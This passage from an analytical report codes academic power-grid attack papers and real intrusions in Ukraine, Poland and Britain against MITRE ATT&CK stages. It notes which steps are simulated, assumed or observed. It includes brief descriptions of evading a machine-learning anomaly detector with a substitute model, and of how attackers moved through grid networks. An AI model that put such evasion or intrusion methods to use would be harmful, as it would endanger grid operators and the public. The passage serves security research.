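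| ICS attack | Disconnect or alter lines | ICS: Impair Process Control, Command Message if through breakers; none if by hand | Assumed, stated | Section 3.2; changed impedances in the simulation |
| ICS attack | Block the area's measurements | ICS: Inhibit Response Function, the sub-technique for blocking reporting messages | Assumed, stated | Section 3.2; missing inputs in the simulation |
| ICS attack | Falsify up to nine neighbouring readings | ICS: Impair Process Control, Reporting Message (T1692.002) | Assumed, stated | Section 3.2; changed inputs in the simulation |
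| ICS attack | Mislead the detector | ATLAS: Defense Evasion, Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Simulated | Section 5.4: success rates |
| ICS attack | Avoid the ordinary bad-data alarm | ICS: Evasion; no technique | Assumed, unstated | None |

Three of the attack rows are "assumed" even though they appear in the experiments, because the program reproduces only their consequences.

A second coder might mark the two recording rows as "argued", because Ren and colleagues name eavesdropping as a way of getting the data. But they give no reason to think it would work, and they cite no control centre that sends such scores over a channel an outsider could reach.

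The validation row is "unclear" because the researchers kept the version of the reinforcement-learning program that performed best on validation data, but didn't specify whether they measured performance with the substitute or the real detector. If they used the substitute, the attacker tested the attack offline and the row should be "simulated". If they used the real detector, the attacker needed feedback from the target after all.

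The row on the bad-data alarm is also open to dispute. The search limits the number and size of the changes but doesn't keep the readings consistent with one another, and Ren and colleagues report no results for the residual test. They even suggest checks against the power-flow equations as a defence. A coder could answer that the attacker doesn't need to avoid the alarm, because operators will already know something is wrong when a whole area stops reporting. But an alarm could prompt them to discard the false readings, which would undo this part of the attack.

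Coders could also disagree on the ATLAS entry for the substitute model. The attacker trains it on the target's outputs, as in Train Proxy via Replication, but collects existing outputs instead of sending queries, which is closer to Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts. Using the broader technique avoids having to choose between them.

### A simulated route from the office to the substation

Sen, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of Multi-Stage Attack and Defense Mechanisms in Smart Grids*, start much earlier in the intrusion. Their simulation, built to produce training data for intrusion detection systems, combines models of a distribution grid and its communication network. They base the attacker's behaviour on ATT&CK for ICS and the ICS Cyber Kill Chain. The simulated attacker exploits a machine, installs malware, connects it to a command server and looks for a way into the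 next part of the network.

The paper describes four intrusions. In the first, the attacker compromises an office workstation, gets past a firewall to data servers in the demilitarized zone, takes over an operator's display and sends malicious commands to an RTU. The second attacker begins with VPN access and can also move between machines in the control centre. The third intrusion begins at an RTU and spreads to others in the same zone, but the firewalls stop it from going further. The fourth also begins at an RTU, but stricter rules prevent it from spreading at all.

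In another experiment, the attacker and a defender learn from 30 successive attacks. The attacker looks for the route with the best combination of speed, damage and chance of success, and the defender adds sensors and other protections. No attack succeeds after the 23rd. The two other papers put no obstacles between the attacker and the measurements, so the attacker can't fail before reaching them.

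Once the attacker controls enough devices, a coordinating program looks for the most harmful commands. It can open breakers, change the output of small generators or alter transformer settings. It tries each change on a snapshot of the grid and keeps those that make conditions worse. If the attacker controls too few influential devices, it creates false readings instead. Sen and colleagues assume that the program has full information about the grid's layout and state.

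A separate simulation tested false data injection on a medium-voltage network. In one case, the attacker changed five readings to hide an overload. In the other, the attacker changed three readings so that a line falsely appeared to carry 109% of its limit. The simulation also included the operator's response. The operator's switching programs returned the grid to normal when the data was accurate, but with false data they relied on incorrect information about the grid. Of the three papers, only this one follows false readings through to an operating decision.

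Passing the residual test may not be enough for the invented overload to be believed. To add 4 MW to the apparent flow on one line, the attack changed a substation's reading from 0.237 MW to −3.763 MW. An operator who knew the site might question why a substation that had been drawing a little power suddenly appeared to be supplying a lot.

The laboratory tests in Aachen covered much less than the simulation. The researchers used a small low-voltage grid with three heating loads, solar inverters and batteries, and a Raspberry Pi computer as the control centre. They compared the laboratory with the simulation during normal operation, one attack that diverted network traffic and two that flooded devices with messages.

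The diversion cut the control centre off from the RTU of the largest solar inverter. Flooding also stopped the control centre from communicating with RTUs. During the attacks, the power flowing through the local substation sometimes exceeded 40 kW, compared with peaks below 30 kW in normal operation. The simulation behaved similarly, apart from small differences in timing. The attacker's laptop was already plugged into a network switch, so the tests don't show how an attacker would get into the network.

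| Phase | Capability needed | Framework entry | Evidence | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Find the most valuable machines | Enterprise: Reconnaissance | Simulated | Section VII: scanning, ranking by outage cost |
| Preparation | Have working malware or a login | Enterprise: Resource Development | Assumed, unstated | None |
| Intrusion | Gain a first foothold | Enterprise or ICS: Initial Access | Assumed, stated | Section IX: starts at a workstation, with VPN access or at an RTU |
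| Management and enablement | Control compromised machines from a command server | ICS: Command and Control | Simulated | Section VI: command server, links to each host |
| Act | Move through the firewalls to the RTUs | Enterprise and ICS: Lateral Movement | Simulated | Section IX: first two intrusions |
| Act | Know the layout and state of the whole grid | ICS: Collection; no technique identifiable | Assumed, stated | Section VI: coordinator's full knowledge |
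| Attack development | Choose commands and calculate false readings | Enterprise: Resource Development; no technique | Simulated | Section VI: coordinator, false-data algorithm |
| Validation | Test the commands before sending them | None | Simulated | Section VI: trials on a snapshot |
| ICS attack | Send harmful commands to equipment | ICS: Impair Process Control, Command Message | Simulated | Sections VI and IX |
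| ICS attack | Replace readings at the RTUs | ICS: Impair Process Control, Reporting Message (T1692.002) | Assumed, stated | Section IX: RTUs already compromised |
| ICS attack | Hide or invent an overload | ICS: Impact, Manipulation of View (T0832) | Simulated | Section IX: two false-data cases |
| Separate laboratory attack | Cut the control centre off from equipment | ICS: Inhibit Response Function, Denial of Service | Demonstrated on equipment | Section VIII: traffic diversion, flooding |

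The laboratory attack has a separate row because it isn't a step in the simulated campaign. Counting it as one would suggest that the researchers had demonstrated the end of that campaign on equipment.

The evidence for false data injection is contradictory. In their conclusion, Sen and colleagues write that they replicated it in both the simulation and the laboratory, but their account of the laboratory tests doesn't include it. In the introduction to the journal version, Sen, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) also write that laboratory tests helped to validate multi-stage attack sequences. A coder who relied on the conclusion would mark the replacement of readings as "demonstrated on equipment", but the coding here follows the description of the experiments. The laboratory setup builds on the group's earlier laboratory study of false data injection, which would deserve its own coding.

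The code for lateral movement depends on what counts as carrying out a step. In the 30 successive attacks, the program compares a random number with an estimated success rate, based partly on public vulnerability data, to determine whether a break-in succeeds. Nobody runs an exploit, even in software, so a strict coder could call this "argued". But "simulated" seems fairer for the whole row, because the program works out which machines the attacker can reach through the firewalls.

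Another coder might choose "simulated" for the first foothold, since the program that attacks later machines could also attack the first one. However, two of the four intrusions begin at an RTU, and a third begins after the attacker has gained VPN access. In a separate exercise on choosing defences, Sen and colleagues give an infected email attachment a probability of 0.67, but only as an input to a risk calculation.

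### Comparing the profiles

All three papers assume that the attacker can get in, and none shows how. Liu and colleagues go straight to the mathematics of the false readings, and Ren and colleagues do the same after granting the attacker a long record of intercepted data. Sen and colleagues simulate the attacker's movement between the office and the substation, but their attacker then knows everything about the grid.

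An attacker who looks weak in one respect can therefore be strong in another. The attacker in Ren and colleagues' paper needs only local knowledge of the grid, rather than the full matrix H required in the 2009 paper, but must also listen to the control centre's detector for a long time, damage lines and block a whole area's measurements. Knowing less about the grid does not by itself make this attacker more realistic.

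The table below gives the number of assumed rows and shows how much the disputed codes could change the result. It excludes the separate laboratory attack and any row that a second coder might mark "not needed".

| Paper | Assumed rows as coded | Fewest after disputes | Most after disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2009) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Ren and colleagues | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
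| Sen and colleagues | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

The multi-stage simulation has the smallest share of assumed steps under every combination, though at the extremes its share is almost the same as the 2009 paper's. A different coder could reverse the order of the other two. The shares also depend on how finely the coder divides each attack. Ren and colleagues' attack has more rows partly because it combines damage to lines, blocked measurements and false readings. The percentages describe these three codings and don't measure how common assumed steps are in the literature.

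## Real grid intrusions coded the same way

The comparison set contains five incidents: the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015, 2016 and 2022, the attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025, and the shutdown of a small British power plant in July 2026. The first four have campaign entries in ATT&CK. The British attack has no entry and hardly anything about it is public, but it belongs in the set because it is recent and stopped the plant from generating.

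The evidence codes for papers need some changes here, since nobody simulates a real intrusion. A step is "observed" if investigators found direct traces of it, such as logs, recovered malware or damaged equipment. It is "inferred" if they concluded it probably happened, and "unknown" if the attack needed it but nobody has published how the attacker did it. An unknown step differs from an assumed step in a paper because a real attacker must have managed it somehow. The codes below are this reference's own, except where the text credits MITRE or another source.

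### The Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers damaged equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also tried to wipe computers at a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, likens the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers also hit a manufacturing company that day, but this coding leaves it out because it isn't part of the grid.

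The farms kept generating electricity but lost contact with the distribution companies that monitor and control them remotely. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too, though losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

The attackers damaged equipment at each farm's grid connection point, an unstaffed substation that raises the voltage to 110 kV. An RTU there reports to the distribution company and carries out its commands. One device serves as both firewall and VPN gateway, and at every affected farm it accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication.

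| Phase | What the attacker did | Framework entry | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Find farms with exposed gateways | Enterprise: Reconnaissance | Unknown | None |
| Preparation | Get a login or an exploit for the gateways | Enterprise: Resource Development | Unknown | Two possible routes, logs erased |
| Intrusion | Enter through the gateway | ICS: Initial Access, External Remote Services (T0822) | Inferred | Exposed VPN, attacker's administrator rights |
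| Management and enablement | Open display computers to remote commands | ICS: Command and Control, Commonly Used Port (T0885) | Observed | Configuration changes on 8 December |
| Act | Scan for equipment | ICS: Discovery, Remote System Discovery (T0846) | Observed | RTU logs from 25 December |
| Act | Log in to the equipment | ICS: Lateral Movement, Default Credentials (T1694.001) | Observed | Default passwords on the damaged devices |
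| Attack development | Prepare corrupted firmware and a wiper | Enterprise: Resource Development, Malware (T1587.001) | Inferred | Firmware version that no farm used |
| Validation | Test the tools | None | Unknown | None |
| ICS attack | Corrupt the RTUs' firmware | ICS: Inhibit Response Function, System Firmware (T1693.001) | Observed | Recovered firmware, event log |
| ICS attack | Delete files on RTUs, relays and display computers | ICS: Inhibit Response Function, Data Destruction (T0809) | Observed | Failed devices, recovered wiper |
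| ICS attack | Lock staff out of the serial converters | ICS: Inhibit Response Function, Change Credential (T0892) | Observed | Changed passwords and addresses |
| ICS attack | Stop the distribution company from monitoring the farm | ICS: Impact, Loss of View (T0829) | Observed | Lost communications |
| ICS attack | Stop the distribution company from controlling the farm | ICS: Impact, Loss of Control (T0827) | Observed | Lost communications |

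Nobody knows how the attackers first took over the gateways, because the attackers reset every gateway to factory settings and erased most of the evidence. CERT Polska gives two possibilities. Some of the gateways had been vulnerable in the past, in some cases for long periods, to attacks that let an outsider run code on them. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords, so one stolen login could have given access to many farms. A second coder might mark the intrusion row as "observed", since the attackers clearly controlled the gateways on the day of the attack.

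Beyond the gateway, the attackers mostly needed default passwords. At some farms, the display computer had a non-default administrator password, and the attackers tried but failed to break in, leaving it undamaged. The intrusion resembles the case in which, according to Assante and Lee, an attacker can bypass Stage 1, but the exposed device was a gateway rather than control equipment, so the attackers still had to find the equipment behind it.

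The corrupted firmware was labeled as a version that none of the farms used, so the attackers probably obtained it elsewhere and altered it in advance. It's less clear whether they tested anything. The destruction was at least partly automated and went through the devices in order of network address, but a failure on one device stopped it from continuing to the next ones in that part of the network. More testing might have revealed this weakness, although the attackers may not have cared.

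The earliest dated trace of the attackers at a farm is from 8 December, three weeks before the damage. They may have been there much longer, since the logs for the earlier period are missing.

### The Polish heat and power plant

The plant's records go back further, to an intrusion between March and May 2025. The intruder reached a jump host, a computer that staff use to connect to other machines, and then the domain controller, which manages the accounts on a Windows network. The intruder was especially interested in machines with "scada" in their names, worked mostly during business hours, and copied the whole account database in July. Unauthorized activity appeared again late in the year and ended with the attempt to wipe the plant's computers.

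| Phase | What the attacker did | Framework entry | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Study the plant from outside | Enterprise: Reconnaissance | Unknown | None |
| Preparation | Get working VPN accounts | Enterprise: Resource Development | Unknown | None |
| Intrusion | Log in through the VPN | Enterprise: Initial Access, External Remote Services (T1133) | Observed | Gateway logs from late 2025 |
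| Management and enablement | Tunnel traffic to an outside server | Enterprise: Command and Control, Proxy (T1090) | Observed | Traces on a workstation |
| Act | Steal credentials | Enterprise: Credential Access, OS Credential Dumping (T1003) | Observed | Security alerts, copied account database |
| Act | Move between computers | Enterprise: Lateral Movement, Remote Services (T1021) | Observed | Remote desktop logins |
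| Act | Take screenshots of devices | ICS: Collection, Screen Capture (T0852) | Observed | Traces of the screenshot tool |
| Attack development | Build a wiper, then revise it | Enterprise: Resource Development, Malware (T1587.001) | Inferred | Two versions with different build dates |
| Validation | Test the wiper | None | Unknown | None |
| ICS attack | Act on control equipment | None | No sign of it | Heat supply unaffected |
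| Separate destructive step | Wipe workstations and servers | Enterprise: Impact, Data Destruction (T1485) | Observed, mostly blocked | Security software, traces on a server |

The plant's security software stopped the wiper after it had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly modified version the same day, but that failed too. They also tried to overwrite server disks directly.

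A strict coder would place this intrusion entirely in Stage 1. The attackers looked for control systems, but the wiper ran on ordinary computers, and there is no record of them touching the equipment that makes heat and power. The site with the longest known access had no known effect on its process, while the farms lost communications after possibly only a few weeks of access.

### What campaign entry C0063 adds and leaves out

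MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), campaign entry C0063, combines all the Polish targets. The nine months of access apply only to the heat plant, but a reader could easily conclude from the combined entry that an attacker spent that time inside the grid and then cut off the farms. Even for the heat plant, MITRE describes the access as continuous since at least March, while CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker was behind the activity in both halves of the year.

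In a smaller example, CERT Polska writes that the attacker could have tried to reuse stolen password hashes, the scrambled forms in which computers store passwords, to reach other systems. MITRE's campaign entry lists the attempt as having happened, so a coder who works only from that entry would mark an inferred step as observed.

MITRE lists 18 ICS techniques for the campaign, counting sub-techniques as part of their parent technique. The ICS matrix has no tactic for building tools, so MITRE lists the malware's development only under Enterprise techniques, citing the revised wiper at the heat plant.

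The ICS list also omits both sub-techniques of Unauthorized Message, so according to MITRE the attackers neither faked readings nor sent unauthorized commands. They did tell RTUs to delete their files, which MITRE codes as Command-Line Interface and Data Destruction. MITRE's definition of Command Message covers actions outside a device's intended function, so a broad reading might include the deletions too. But there is no record of the attackers telling a breaker to open.

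CERT Polska's own ICS mapping lists the corrupted firmware twice, once under Inhibit Response Function and once under Impair Process Control. The second listing is for Module Firmware but has the identifier T0892, which belongs to Change Credential. MITRE's entry lists the corrupted firmware under System Firmware and, because the RTUs then kept rebooting, under Device Restart/Shutdown. It doesn't use Module Firmware. This report puts the corrupted firmware only under Inhibit Response Function, because the damage prevented the distribution companies from responding and left generation unchanged. Using CERT Polska's mapping would add Impair Process Control, a tactic the Ukrainian attacks depended on, to the Polish attacks.

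### Who attacked Poland

Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which group they belonged to. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely match those used by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and Symantec calls Dragonfly. This would be the first destructive attack publicly attributed to that group. MITRE notes that some reports link the activity to Dragonfly, which it associates with Russia's security service, the FSB. Other reports attribute the wiping to Sandworm Team, part of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU.

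The wiper found at the farms and the heat plant somewhat resembles earlier Sandworm tools, but CERT Polska considers the similarity too weak for an attribution and can't determine whether Sandworm took part. The reports could be reconciled if one group broke in and another did the wiping. However, the infrastructure that CERT Polska links to Static Tundra also carried the VPN connections used to deploy the wiper, which makes such a split less likely.

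A coder doesn't need to decide between the two, since the steps are the same whoever took them. Using a group's history to fill gaps in the evidence risks coding steps that never happened. For example, a coder who assumed that Sandworm was responsible might infer unauthorized commands from its record in Ukraine, although nobody found any in Poland.

### The Ukrainian attacks of 2015, 2016 and 2022

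All three Ukrainian attacks involved unauthorized commands, and MITRE attributes all three to Sandworm Team.

| Attack | Likely first access | Effect | Time between | Techniques that produced the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | May 2014 | 23 December 2015 | About 19 months | Graphical User Interface, Command Message, Manipulation of Control |
| 2016 | February 2016 | 17 December 2016 | About ten months | Command Message, Brute Force I/O, Manipulation of Control |
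| 2022 | June 2022 (first seen) | October 2022 (last seen) | About four months | Autorun Image, System Binary Proxy Execution, Command Message |

In 2015, the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. According to Idaho National Laboratory, operators at one company saw their own cursors move as the attackers opened the breakers, and the attackers used the same method at a second company. At the third, they used a rogue program to send the commands directly to the distribution management system.

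The attackers also made recovery harder. MITRE's *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack (C0028)* records that they overwrote the firmware of the converters between the control centres and the substations, which blocked both commands and readings. The operators lost their view of the grid, but the attackers didn't feed them false readings. Engineers restored power within six hours by operating the substations by hand, and the companies were still running them that way more than two months later.

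The 19-month figure depends on an uncertain starting point. Idaho National Laboratory considers phishing the likely way in, and one of the companies received an infected email in May 2014 as part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railway administration. Another phishing attack hit a power company in western Ukraine in late March 2015. If the attackers got in that way, they needed only about nine months.

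The 2016 attack hit one transmission substation and caused an outage of just over an hour in and around Kyiv. The attackers probably entered the transmission company's office network in February, but Idaho National Laboratory says they first captured credentials on 1 December. They launched Industroyer, malware designed for substations, on the night of 17 December. They may therefore have spent less than three weeks on the part of the intrusion closest to the equipment.

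MITRE's *2016 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023) includes neither unauthorized commands nor any Impact techniques in its ICS list, so anyone who coded the attack from that page alone would miss the outage. Both appear in MITRE's separate entry for the malware, *Industroyer* (2021). But a malware entry describes what a program can do, which may be more than it achieved in one attack. For instance, *Industroyer* lists Denial of Service against protective relays, while Idaho National Laboratory describes this part of the 2016 attack as an attempt.

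Industroyer is also the closest case in the comparison set to false data injection. One of its modules could send a status value that misled operators about the state of protective relays, which MITRE codes as Manipulation of View. Idaho National Laboratory lists the same technique among the steps of the 2016 attack. This deception was cruder than the academic attacks because it used a fixed status value instead of a set of readings chosen to agree with one another.

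In 2022, the attackers sent commands to substations through the electricity company's own SCADA software. MITRE's *2022 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2024) describes how they used their control of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to get a script onto the SCADA server. They also wiped files on the office network. The entry lists no Impact technique for control systems, so a coder needs another source for the effect on the power supply.

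MITRE lists no Resource Development techniques for the 2016 and 2022 campaigns, even in the Enterprise matrix, although someone must have developed the Industroyer malware. MITRE could record tool development for the Poland attack because the attackers revised their wiper during the attack and investigators recovered both versions. An entry that omits the tactic is therefore poor evidence that the attackers built nothing.

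Another Ukrainian incident, in 2022, involved Industroyer2, a successor to Industroyer. Industroyer2 isn't in the comparison set because MITRE lists it as malware, not a campaign, but Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Industroyer2* (2025) also records unauthorized commands.

### The British power plant

The British plant was offline for four days in July 2026, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). The Telegraph broke the story on 22 August, and the energy minister, Michael Shanks, then confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", which he did not name. The outage had no noticeable effect on the national power supply.

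Tahir (2026) reports in *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* that hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard are suspected of the attack. On a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026), in *Никаких взрывов, только смена IP-адресов*, describes a remotely operated generator of about 15 MW and a change of IP addresses. Neither detail is in the minister's statement as Zorz quotes it. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told reporters that nothing had been released about how the attack happened.

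Only the effect can be coded, because every other stage is unknown. Even the effect is ambiguous, since the attackers may have stopped the generator or staff may have shut it down to contain the intrusion.

Details from similar attacks are not evidence about the British plant, so they cannot fill these gaps. For example, *Wake-Up Call for CNI After Iranian Attack Shuts Down UK Power Plant* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Iran-backed hackers disrupted industrial controllers in at least 12 US states in late July, and MITRE records unauthorized commands in a 2026 Iranian campaign against water systems. The attackers in Poland also changed the network addresses of some devices.

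### Tactics by incident

The table combines ICS and Enterprise techniques and sorts them by what the attackers were trying to do. For 2016, it includes what Industroyer was built to do. A dash means this coding has no clear example of that tactic.

| Tactic | Ukraine 2015 | Ukraine 2016 | Ukraine 2022 | Polish farms | Polish heat plant | British plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Phishing (inferred), VPN | Phishing (inferred) | Unknown | VPN gateway (inferred) | VPN accounts | Unknown |
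| Execution | Operators' screens | Scripts, malware | Scripts on SCADA server | Commands on RTUs | Scheduled task | Unknown |
| Persistence | Backdoors | Altered Notepad program | Web shell | Default accounts | VPN accounts | Unknown |
| Privilege Escalation | – | New privileged accounts | – | Gateway administrator rights | Forged login ticket | Unknown |
| Evasion | Disguised files | Disguised files | Disguised services | Disguised firewall rule | Disguised firewall rule | Unknown |
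| Discovery | Search for equipment | Search for equipment | – | Network scans | Network scans | Unknown |
| Lateral Movement | Stolen accounts | Stolen accounts | Copied tools | Default passwords | Remote desktop | Unknown |
| Collection | – | Equipment status | – | – | Screenshots, files | Unknown |
| Command and Control | Web traffic | Web traffic, proxy | Encrypted tunnel | Opened port | Tunnel | Unknown |
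| Inhibit Response Function | Overwritten converters | Wiper, attack on relays | – | Corrupted firmware, deleted files | – | Unknown |
| Impair Process Control | Unauthorized commands | Unauthorized commands | Unauthorized commands | – | – | Unknown |
| Impact | Six-hour outage | One-hour outage | Wiped office files | Lost view and control | Wiper, mostly blocked | Four days offline |

The security company Secura maintains a much larger collection, the Operational Technology Cyber Attack Database (OTCAD). *OTCAD* (Kempinski, 2021) covers 133 attacks on control systems in all industries between 1988 and 2020. Of these, 72, including 17 in power and utilities, had enough public information to map at least one technique. Only 25 had enough to map every tactic.

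The database resembles the comparison set at Initial Access and Impact, the two ends of an attack, which news reports usually cover. For nearly every other tactic, the most common codes are "unknown" and "not applicable", which Kempinski also separates. The Ukrainian and Polish cases document these middle steps much better, mainly because investigators studied them unusually closely. Most attacks in the database look more like the British column.

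Kempinski also uses stricter coding rules. It accepts only what a source presents as fact, so the likely phishing emails in Ukraine would count as unknown. It excludes attacks that affected only office systems, which would rule out the attack on the Polish heat plant.

The collections differ most on Impair Process Control. This tactic appears in all three Ukrainian attacks, but Kempinski found that it did not apply to most attacks in the database, since it requires an attacker with specific intentions. The database includes worms, ransomware and 13 attacks by disgruntled employees. Unauthorized commands are therefore typical of the best-known grid attacks, but not of attacks on control systems in general.

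Falsified readings are rare in both. Kempinski compared two versions of ATT&CK and gave Spoof Reporting Message, under the tactic Evasion, as the example of a technique that no attack in the database had used. The database could still contain false readings sent to disturb a process, because MITRE also lists the technique under Impair Process Control.

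## Which stages the papers skip and whether the omission matters

Academic papers on grid attacks tend to leave out how the attacker gets into the network, stays there, reaches the control equipment and tests the attack. How much this matters depends on what a paper concludes. A proof that false readings can pass the residual test holds even if nobody breaks into a control centre, but an estimate of how often such attacks will happen is of little use unless it accounts for the break-in.

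### Published reviews

Nobody appears to have counted assumed steps across the whole literature on grid attacks, but several narrower studies are relevant. Singer, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity*, surveyed 18 grid experts about four threats: false data injection, takeover of substation circuit breakers, takeover of power plants, and MadIoT, in which an attacker switches large numbers of high-wattage household devices on or off at once. In a summary for Carnegie Mellon University, three members of the team report that the experts differed widely on how likely and how damaging each threat was, and that average confidence was below 25% for many of the estimates. Results from earlier simulations also conflicted. The original MadIoT analysis found that a 2% rise in demand could cause a blackout, while later work found no effect at 1% and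 very little at 10%.

Singer and colleagues suspected that the disagreements came from how researchers model threats. They named five likely causes: unrealistic grid layouts, unrealistic attacker capabilities, too few scenarios, important grid processes missing from simulators, and processes modelled incorrectly. The team then varied these factors in its own modelling framework and found that each significantly affected the outcome of attacks.

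The survey's eighteen participants are too few to show how common any opinion is, but the modelling results don't depend on the survey. Those results went in both directions. MadIoT attacks turned out to be much less feasible on realistic grids, whereas breaker takeovers were much more feasible in emergencies and might need fewer substations than earlier models suggested. Only one of the five causes concerns the attacker, so a paper could document every step of an intrusion and still get the outcome wrong because its simulator has no automatic load shedding.

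Biebel and colleagues (2025) compared the literature with vulnerability records instead of expert opinion. According to ISES's *Identifying key attacks on an IEEE 9-Bus System*, they identified the standards and protocols needed to monitor and control a standard nine-bus grid model, then mapped attack techniques from the literature and public vulnerability records to the ICS matrix. Denial of service, unauthorized command messages and man-in-the-middle attacks were among the most discussed techniques, and the research and the vulnerability records differed in which techniques they emphasised.

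In all three, the attacker normally already has a connection to the equipment or its traffic. Unauthorized commands are also prominent, so academics evidently discuss them as well as attacks on measurements, which weakens the contrast between academic attacks on measurements and real attacks through commands. But vulnerability records are an imperfect substitute for real attacks because they list flaws in products. They would not include a password that a company reused across its sites, for example.

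*Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids* surveys 36 publications and provides the closest thing to a count of missing stages. All but one examined effects on either the communication network or the power grid, but not both. Among those on false data injection, 12 covered the grid and six covered the network. A simulation without a network cannot show an attacker moving through one, so most of these papers could not have tested lateral movement. Later papers, including the multi-stage simulation by Sen and colleagues, cover both the network and the grid.

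The larger mapping study *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* found a similar imbalance in earlier work. More than 90% of its 118 studies dealt with data integrity, attacks on sensors dominated, and very few papers considered communication. Reda and colleagues sort false data injection attacks by how the attacker constructs them, what they target and what effect they have, not by stage of intrusion. Sande-Ríos and colleagues conclude that most of the grid security literature ignores what a real adversary would want, know and be able to do, but they give no figure.

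None of these reviews counts the stages assumed in attacks on grid machine-learning models, and no other published review seems to. Applying Biebel and colleagues' method to these attacks would miss the steps of imitating or probing a model, because the ICS matrix has no techniques for them.

### Initial access

The table compares what papers usually assume with what happened in the real intrusions in the comparison set. The column on papers is based on the codings and reviews above, so it describes a common pattern, not a measured average.

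| Stage | What papers usually grant | What the comparison set shows | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A position on the network, or control of a meter | Phishing, VPN logins, exposed gateways; sometimes unknown | Which readings and devices the attacker can reach |
| Persistence | Time to collect data | Three weeks to about 19 months from first trace to effect | Attacks that learn the grid or a model from intercepted data |
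| Lateral movement | Control of every device the attack needs | Stolen accounts, default passwords; one intrusion with no sign of reaching control equipment | How many readings the attacker can falsify together |
| Tool development and testing | A tool that works first time | Recovered malware; hardly any evidence on testing | Whether the attack avoids an alarm on the first attempt |

Some papers don't model any systems that an attacker would have to break into. *Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) compares false data injection with denial of service and denial of data by simulating 24 hours on a standard 14-bus grid. The simulation runs entirely in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, and has no office network or firewall for the attacker to get past. Other papers cover access in a sentence or two. In *Comprehensively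 Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids*, the attacker gets in through a poorly secured site, such as an unstaffed substation, or remotely, for example by phishing.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker could get in, because real attackers did so by fairly ordinary means in the cases where investigators could tell how. It is harder to justify assuming that the attacker gets a convenient place in the network. In the same paper, for example, the attacker cannot fully choose where they land. In one simulation, the attacker floods two RTUs with connection requests. Both keep reporting because the overloaded link isn't on their route to the control centre, but the control centre loses readings from the 51 of the network's 119 RTUs that depend on that link. The researchers conclude that the impact depends mainly on the attacker's location and timing. Deleting 51 sets of readings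 from a simulation would produce the same loss of visibility, but it wouldn't show whether an attacker could cause that loss from any single entry point.

Researchers can also measure access instead of assuming it. In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) searched internet scan data for solar inverters and the systems that monitor them. They found 66,379 exposed hosts in more than 150 countries, at least 11,826 of them associated with known vulnerabilities. On the Hawaiian island of Oahu, they found 571 exposed and vulnerable devices, which they checked by hand and grouped into units with a total capacity of 41.1 MW. They added these units to a synthetic model of the island's transmission grid and calculated the most harmful settings an attacker could choose. Under those settings, voltage in the model fell more than 10% below normal at 18 of 37 buses, and six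 of 89 lines overloaded.

Raymaker and colleagues contrast their work with earlier studies of household devices, which assume an attacker who controls millions of hypothetical devices. Their own attacker doesn't need lateral movement, since each device is reachable directly from the internet. A coder would still mark initial access as "argued" and not "demonstrated", because the researchers inferred what an attacker could do from scans and documented functions. They acknowledge that their grid results are an upper bound, which assumes that one attacker controls all the Oahu devices and coordinates them well. They also say the attackers in Poland exploited known vulnerabilities, but CERT Polska gives this as only one of two possibilities. Even so, an inventory of exposed devices supports an access assumption far better than a citation of the 2015 attack on Ukraine does.

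### Persistence

Papers rarely discuss how the attacker stays in the network, and some attacks hardly require persistence. An attacker who copies the matrix H from a server and immediately sends one set of false readings needs only brief access.

Attacks that learn from intercepted data need more time. Collecting enough readings to learn the grid's parameters can take several hours, according to Xu, Higgins and colleagues (2022) in *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack*.

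Several hours is short compared with the intrusions in the comparison set, the fastest of which lasted three weeks, so persistence is probably the easiest of the four stages to assume. But time on the office network doesn't help an attacker who has to listen to measurements. In the 2016 attack on Ukraine, for example, the attackers may have spent less than three weeks close to the equipment. That would be plenty of time to learn H, but perhaps not to collect the record of disruptions that the attack by Ren and colleagues needs.

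### Lateral movement into the operational network

This is the stage where real attackers have most clearly been stopped. The intruder at the Polish heat and power plant apparently never reached the control equipment. Firewalls also confined two of the four intrusions that Sen and colleagues simulated. A paper that assumes the attacker has already completed this stage therefore leaves out a real obstacle.

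The more places an attacker has to control, the larger the obstacle. Carnegie Mellon University's summary gives the example of an implausibly powerful attacker who manipulates every sensor or breaker in a region. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of taking over any one substation. If the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds at two particular substations 64% of the time, but at 20 only about 1% of the time. The smallest attacks Liu and colleagues found involve meters at two buses, so this objection applies much less to them than to attacks that alter every reading.

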